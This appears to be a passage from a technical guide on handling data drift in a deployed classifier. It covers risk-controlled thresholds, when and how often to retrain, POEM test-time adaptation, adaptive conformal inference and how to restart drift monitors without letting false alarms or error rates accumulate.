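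The theorem requires a loss that never rises when the classifier becomes more cautious. The share of all cases that the classifier answers wrongly meets this requirement, unlike the error rate among the cases it answers. In the running example, this share is 70 out of 1,000, so the operator would set a limit of 7%.

*Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) achieves the same kind of guarantee by betting. Each possible threshold is presumed unsafe, and the operator may use it only after a bettor has won enough money betting against that presumption. The method also lets the operator choose which cases to label.

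Both methods assume that calibration and future cases come from the same process, or that the operator knows the exact weights connecting the two. They keep repeated recalibration safe after a shift but do not detect the next shift.

### How many cases retraining needs

Retraining usually needs more data than moving a threshold. According to *When to Retrain after Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026), a model trained too early may learn noise, while waiting too long keeps the outdated model in use. Training a trial model after every new batch would show when there is enough data, but this takes too much computation for large models.

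CALIPER uses a much simpler test to decide when to retrain on measurements that follow one another in time, such as readings from a machine. It predicts each new reading from similar earlier ones and repeats this with narrower and narrower definitions of "similar". If narrowing the definition never increases the total error, and enough similar readings remain, the data have a clear local pattern and retraining can begin. Across four kinds of data and three kinds of model, using CALIPER to time retraining worked at least as well as waiting for the best fixed amount of data.

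The method relies on each reading depending on the one before. Readings from patients who arrive independently lack this dependence, so the operator in the running example would need to set aside some new labelled cases to check a retrained model.

### Fixed and variable retraining schedules

Vovk and colleagues propose two schedules for operators who expect to retrain anyway. Both use the three folds and the two-of-three rule described earlier. The three models trained on the folds are used only for monitoring, and users get predictions from a model trained on all the data. The table gives the rules for a model with a planned lifespan of one million observations.

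| | Variable schedule | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Planned retraining | None | After one million observations |
| Retrain early if | Two of three martingales reach 100 | Two of three martingales reach 100 |
| Or if | Two of three Shiryaev–Roberts statistics reach 1,000,000 | Two of three CUSUM statistics reach 400,000 |
| If nothing changes | Retraining at an unpredictable time | Early retraining with a probability of at most 3% |

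The first rule is for detecting changes soon after the start, before the martingales have fallen close to zero, and the second is for detecting later changes. In the fixed schedule, each rule adds at most 1.5 percentage points to the probability of retraining early when there is no need.

If the data distribution doesn't change, the variable schedule triggers retraining at a false alarm rather than on a planned date. In the simulations described earlier, the false alarm came after a median of 0.78 million observations and a mean of 1.125 million, with a standard deviation almost as large as the mean. Vovk and colleagues warn that this variability is inconvenient if retraining needs planning. An operator who has to book staff or arrange an approval should prefer the fixed schedule.

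One million observations take nearly 14 years at 200 answers a day, so the running example needs a shorter lifespan. For a lifespan of one year, or 73,000 answers, the Shiryaev–Roberts threshold would be 73,000, and the operator would find the CUSUM threshold by simulation.

Vovk and colleagues also recommend adding new observations to the test in shuffled batches. If difficult cases tend to come in the morning, shuffling each day's cases keeps that pattern from triggering an alarm. However, the monitor can then respond only once a day.

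### When retraining is worth its cost

None of these rules includes the cost of retraining. Suppose retraining costs the operator the same as 5,000 wrong answers, and the classifier gives 6,000 answers a month. If retraining lowers the error rate from 20% to 10%, it prevents 600 wrong answers a month and recovers its cost in a little over eight months. If another shift is likely before then, passing more cases to people may be cheaper.

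Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, turn this comparison into a rule. They minimise

α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates over all periods),

where α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. In the example, α is 5,000/6,000, or about 0.83.

The UPF method records how accurate past models were on later data. A simple regression then forecasts the accuracy of the current model and of a possible new one. UPF uses the 95th percentile of the total cost as a pessimistic estimate, and retrains if this estimate is lower with retraining than without.

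The table compares UPF with retraining after every alarm from drift detectors such as ADWIN. The task was to predict whether electricity prices would rise or fall.

| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN at the 5% level | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

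ADWIN led to one retraining on average at both retraining costs, which was too many when the cost was high and too few when it was low. Over a range of costs, UPF had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets. On the seventh, flight delays, it came a close second to the method of *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023), which weighs the cost of retraining against the mistakes expected from an outdated model.

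Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. If L is the largest difference in error rate between models trained on consecutive periods, the best schedule over T periods has at most

T − √(α/L)

retrainings. Suppose the data drift slowly and L is 1 percentage point. With α = 0.83 and 12 months, the limit is 2.9, so more than two retrainings a year would be wasteful.

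In the main experiments, UPF had seven earlier periods to learn from. A forecast based on past periods cannot predict a new strain that appears suddenly, so an operator who uses cost-aware retraining for slow drift still needs an alarm for abrupt changes.

### Correcting the model continuously

Another approach is to adjust the model a little after every case. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, do this for image classifiers without labels. Their method, POEM, watches the entropy of the classifier's predictions. Let u be the share of old images with a lower entropy than the new one. Without a shift, u is uniform, so a bettor can buy the ticket

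1 + ε(u − 0.5),

where ε is the stake learned from earlier images.

POEM uses the same stake to correct the model. It replaces u with

ε × u²/2 + (1 − ε/2) × u,

and nudges the model towards the entropy at that position among the old images. If ε = 1 and the new image is at the 80th percentile, its target is the 72nd. If the bettor has found no evidence of a shift, ε stays near 0 and the target is close to the current value, so the model hardly changes.

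On the most severely damaged photographs in a standard collection, POEM raised one classifier's accuracy from 51.65% to 67.36%, while the adaptation method TENT raised it to 62.21%. On a second classifier, POEM raised accuracy from 31.4% to 38.9%, while TENT lowered it to 25.5%. On undamaged photographs, POEM left both accuracy and calibration almost unchanged.

The method assumes that the damage does not change the correct label, so it can't correct a concept shift. Bar and colleagues warn that a change in how common each class is may also trigger needless adjustments. The operator should also monitor a frozen copy of the model, as with any model that adapts.

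Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, needs labels but does not change the model. It adjusts the nominal miss rate used to build the prediction sets. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the nominal rate by 0.9 percentage points and each hit raises it by 0.1. These adjustments balance when one case in ten is a miss, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10% even if the data keep changing.

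This guarantee holds only on average over time. A useless model could meet it by listing every label nine times out of ten and no labels the tenth time. The operator should therefore also track the size of the prediction sets, and retrain the model if they become too large to be useful.

| Approach | When something changes | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair after an alarm | After strong evidence of a shift | Scores, and new labels for most repairs | Ignores the cost of the repair |
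| Scheduled retraining | On fixed dates | New labelled data by each date | Leaves an abrupt shift uncorrected until the next date |
| Cost-aware retraining | When the forecast savings exceed the cost | Records of several earlier models | Cannot forecast a new kind of shift |
| POEM | After every input | Inputs only | Cannot correct a concept shift |
| Adaptive conformal inference | After every label | Prompt labels | Controls only the long-run average |

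### Restarting the monitor

After recalibrating or retraining, the operator resets the monitor's wealth to 1 and replaces its comparison set, because the earlier evidence was about the old threshold or model. The risk-tracking test of Podkopaev and Ramdas also needs a new labelled sample, separate from the cases used to set the threshold.

A retrained model may need time to settle before the monitor starts. Ng and Ciletti note that without this pause, their system would reset or extend the model again before it had seen enough data to learn from. Repeated automatic responses like these caused the runaway errors on the weather stream described in the previous section. Ng and Ciletti also suggest storing old models, so that the system can try them first if earlier conditions return, as they might every flu season.

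Restarting the test after each repair can let the error rate creep upwards. Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points above the error rate after the latest repair. If each repair leaves the rate 4 points higher than the one before, each rise is within the tolerance, yet five repairs take the rate from 10% to 30%. Keeping the same upper limit on the error rate through all repairs prevents this.

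The chances of a false alarm also add up. If every restart has a 5% chance of ever raising one, ten restarts together have a chance of up to 50%. To keep the total within 5%, the operator can give start number j a share of

5% / (j × (j + 1)).

The first monitor then has a false-alarm probability of 2.5% and an alarm threshold of 40. The threshold is 120 for the second monitor, 240 for the third and 2,200 for the tenth. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the threshold, the tenth monitor takes only about twice as long as the first to detect the same shift, or about 173 answers compared with 83 at the earlier growth rate of 0.0444 per answer.

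The same arithmetic applies to recalibration. If each new calibration set has a 10% chance of missing its target, ten independent sets have a 65% chance of at least one miss. Hultberg and colleagues avoid this for a growing set by dividing the permitted error among doublings of its size instead of among recalibrations. If the total permitted error is 10%, the first doubling gets 6.1%, the second 1.5% and the third 0.7%. The operator can recalibrate any number of times within a doubling without using more of the permitted error, but a set that starts again after a shift needs a new error allowance.

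An operator who expects many repairs can limit the frequency of false alarms instead. Vovk and colleagues cite a proof that if the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure restarts after each alarm, without ever raising its threshold c, at most 1/c of observations trigger a false alarm in the long run. With c = 10,000 and 200 answers a day, that is at most one false alarm every 50 days on average.
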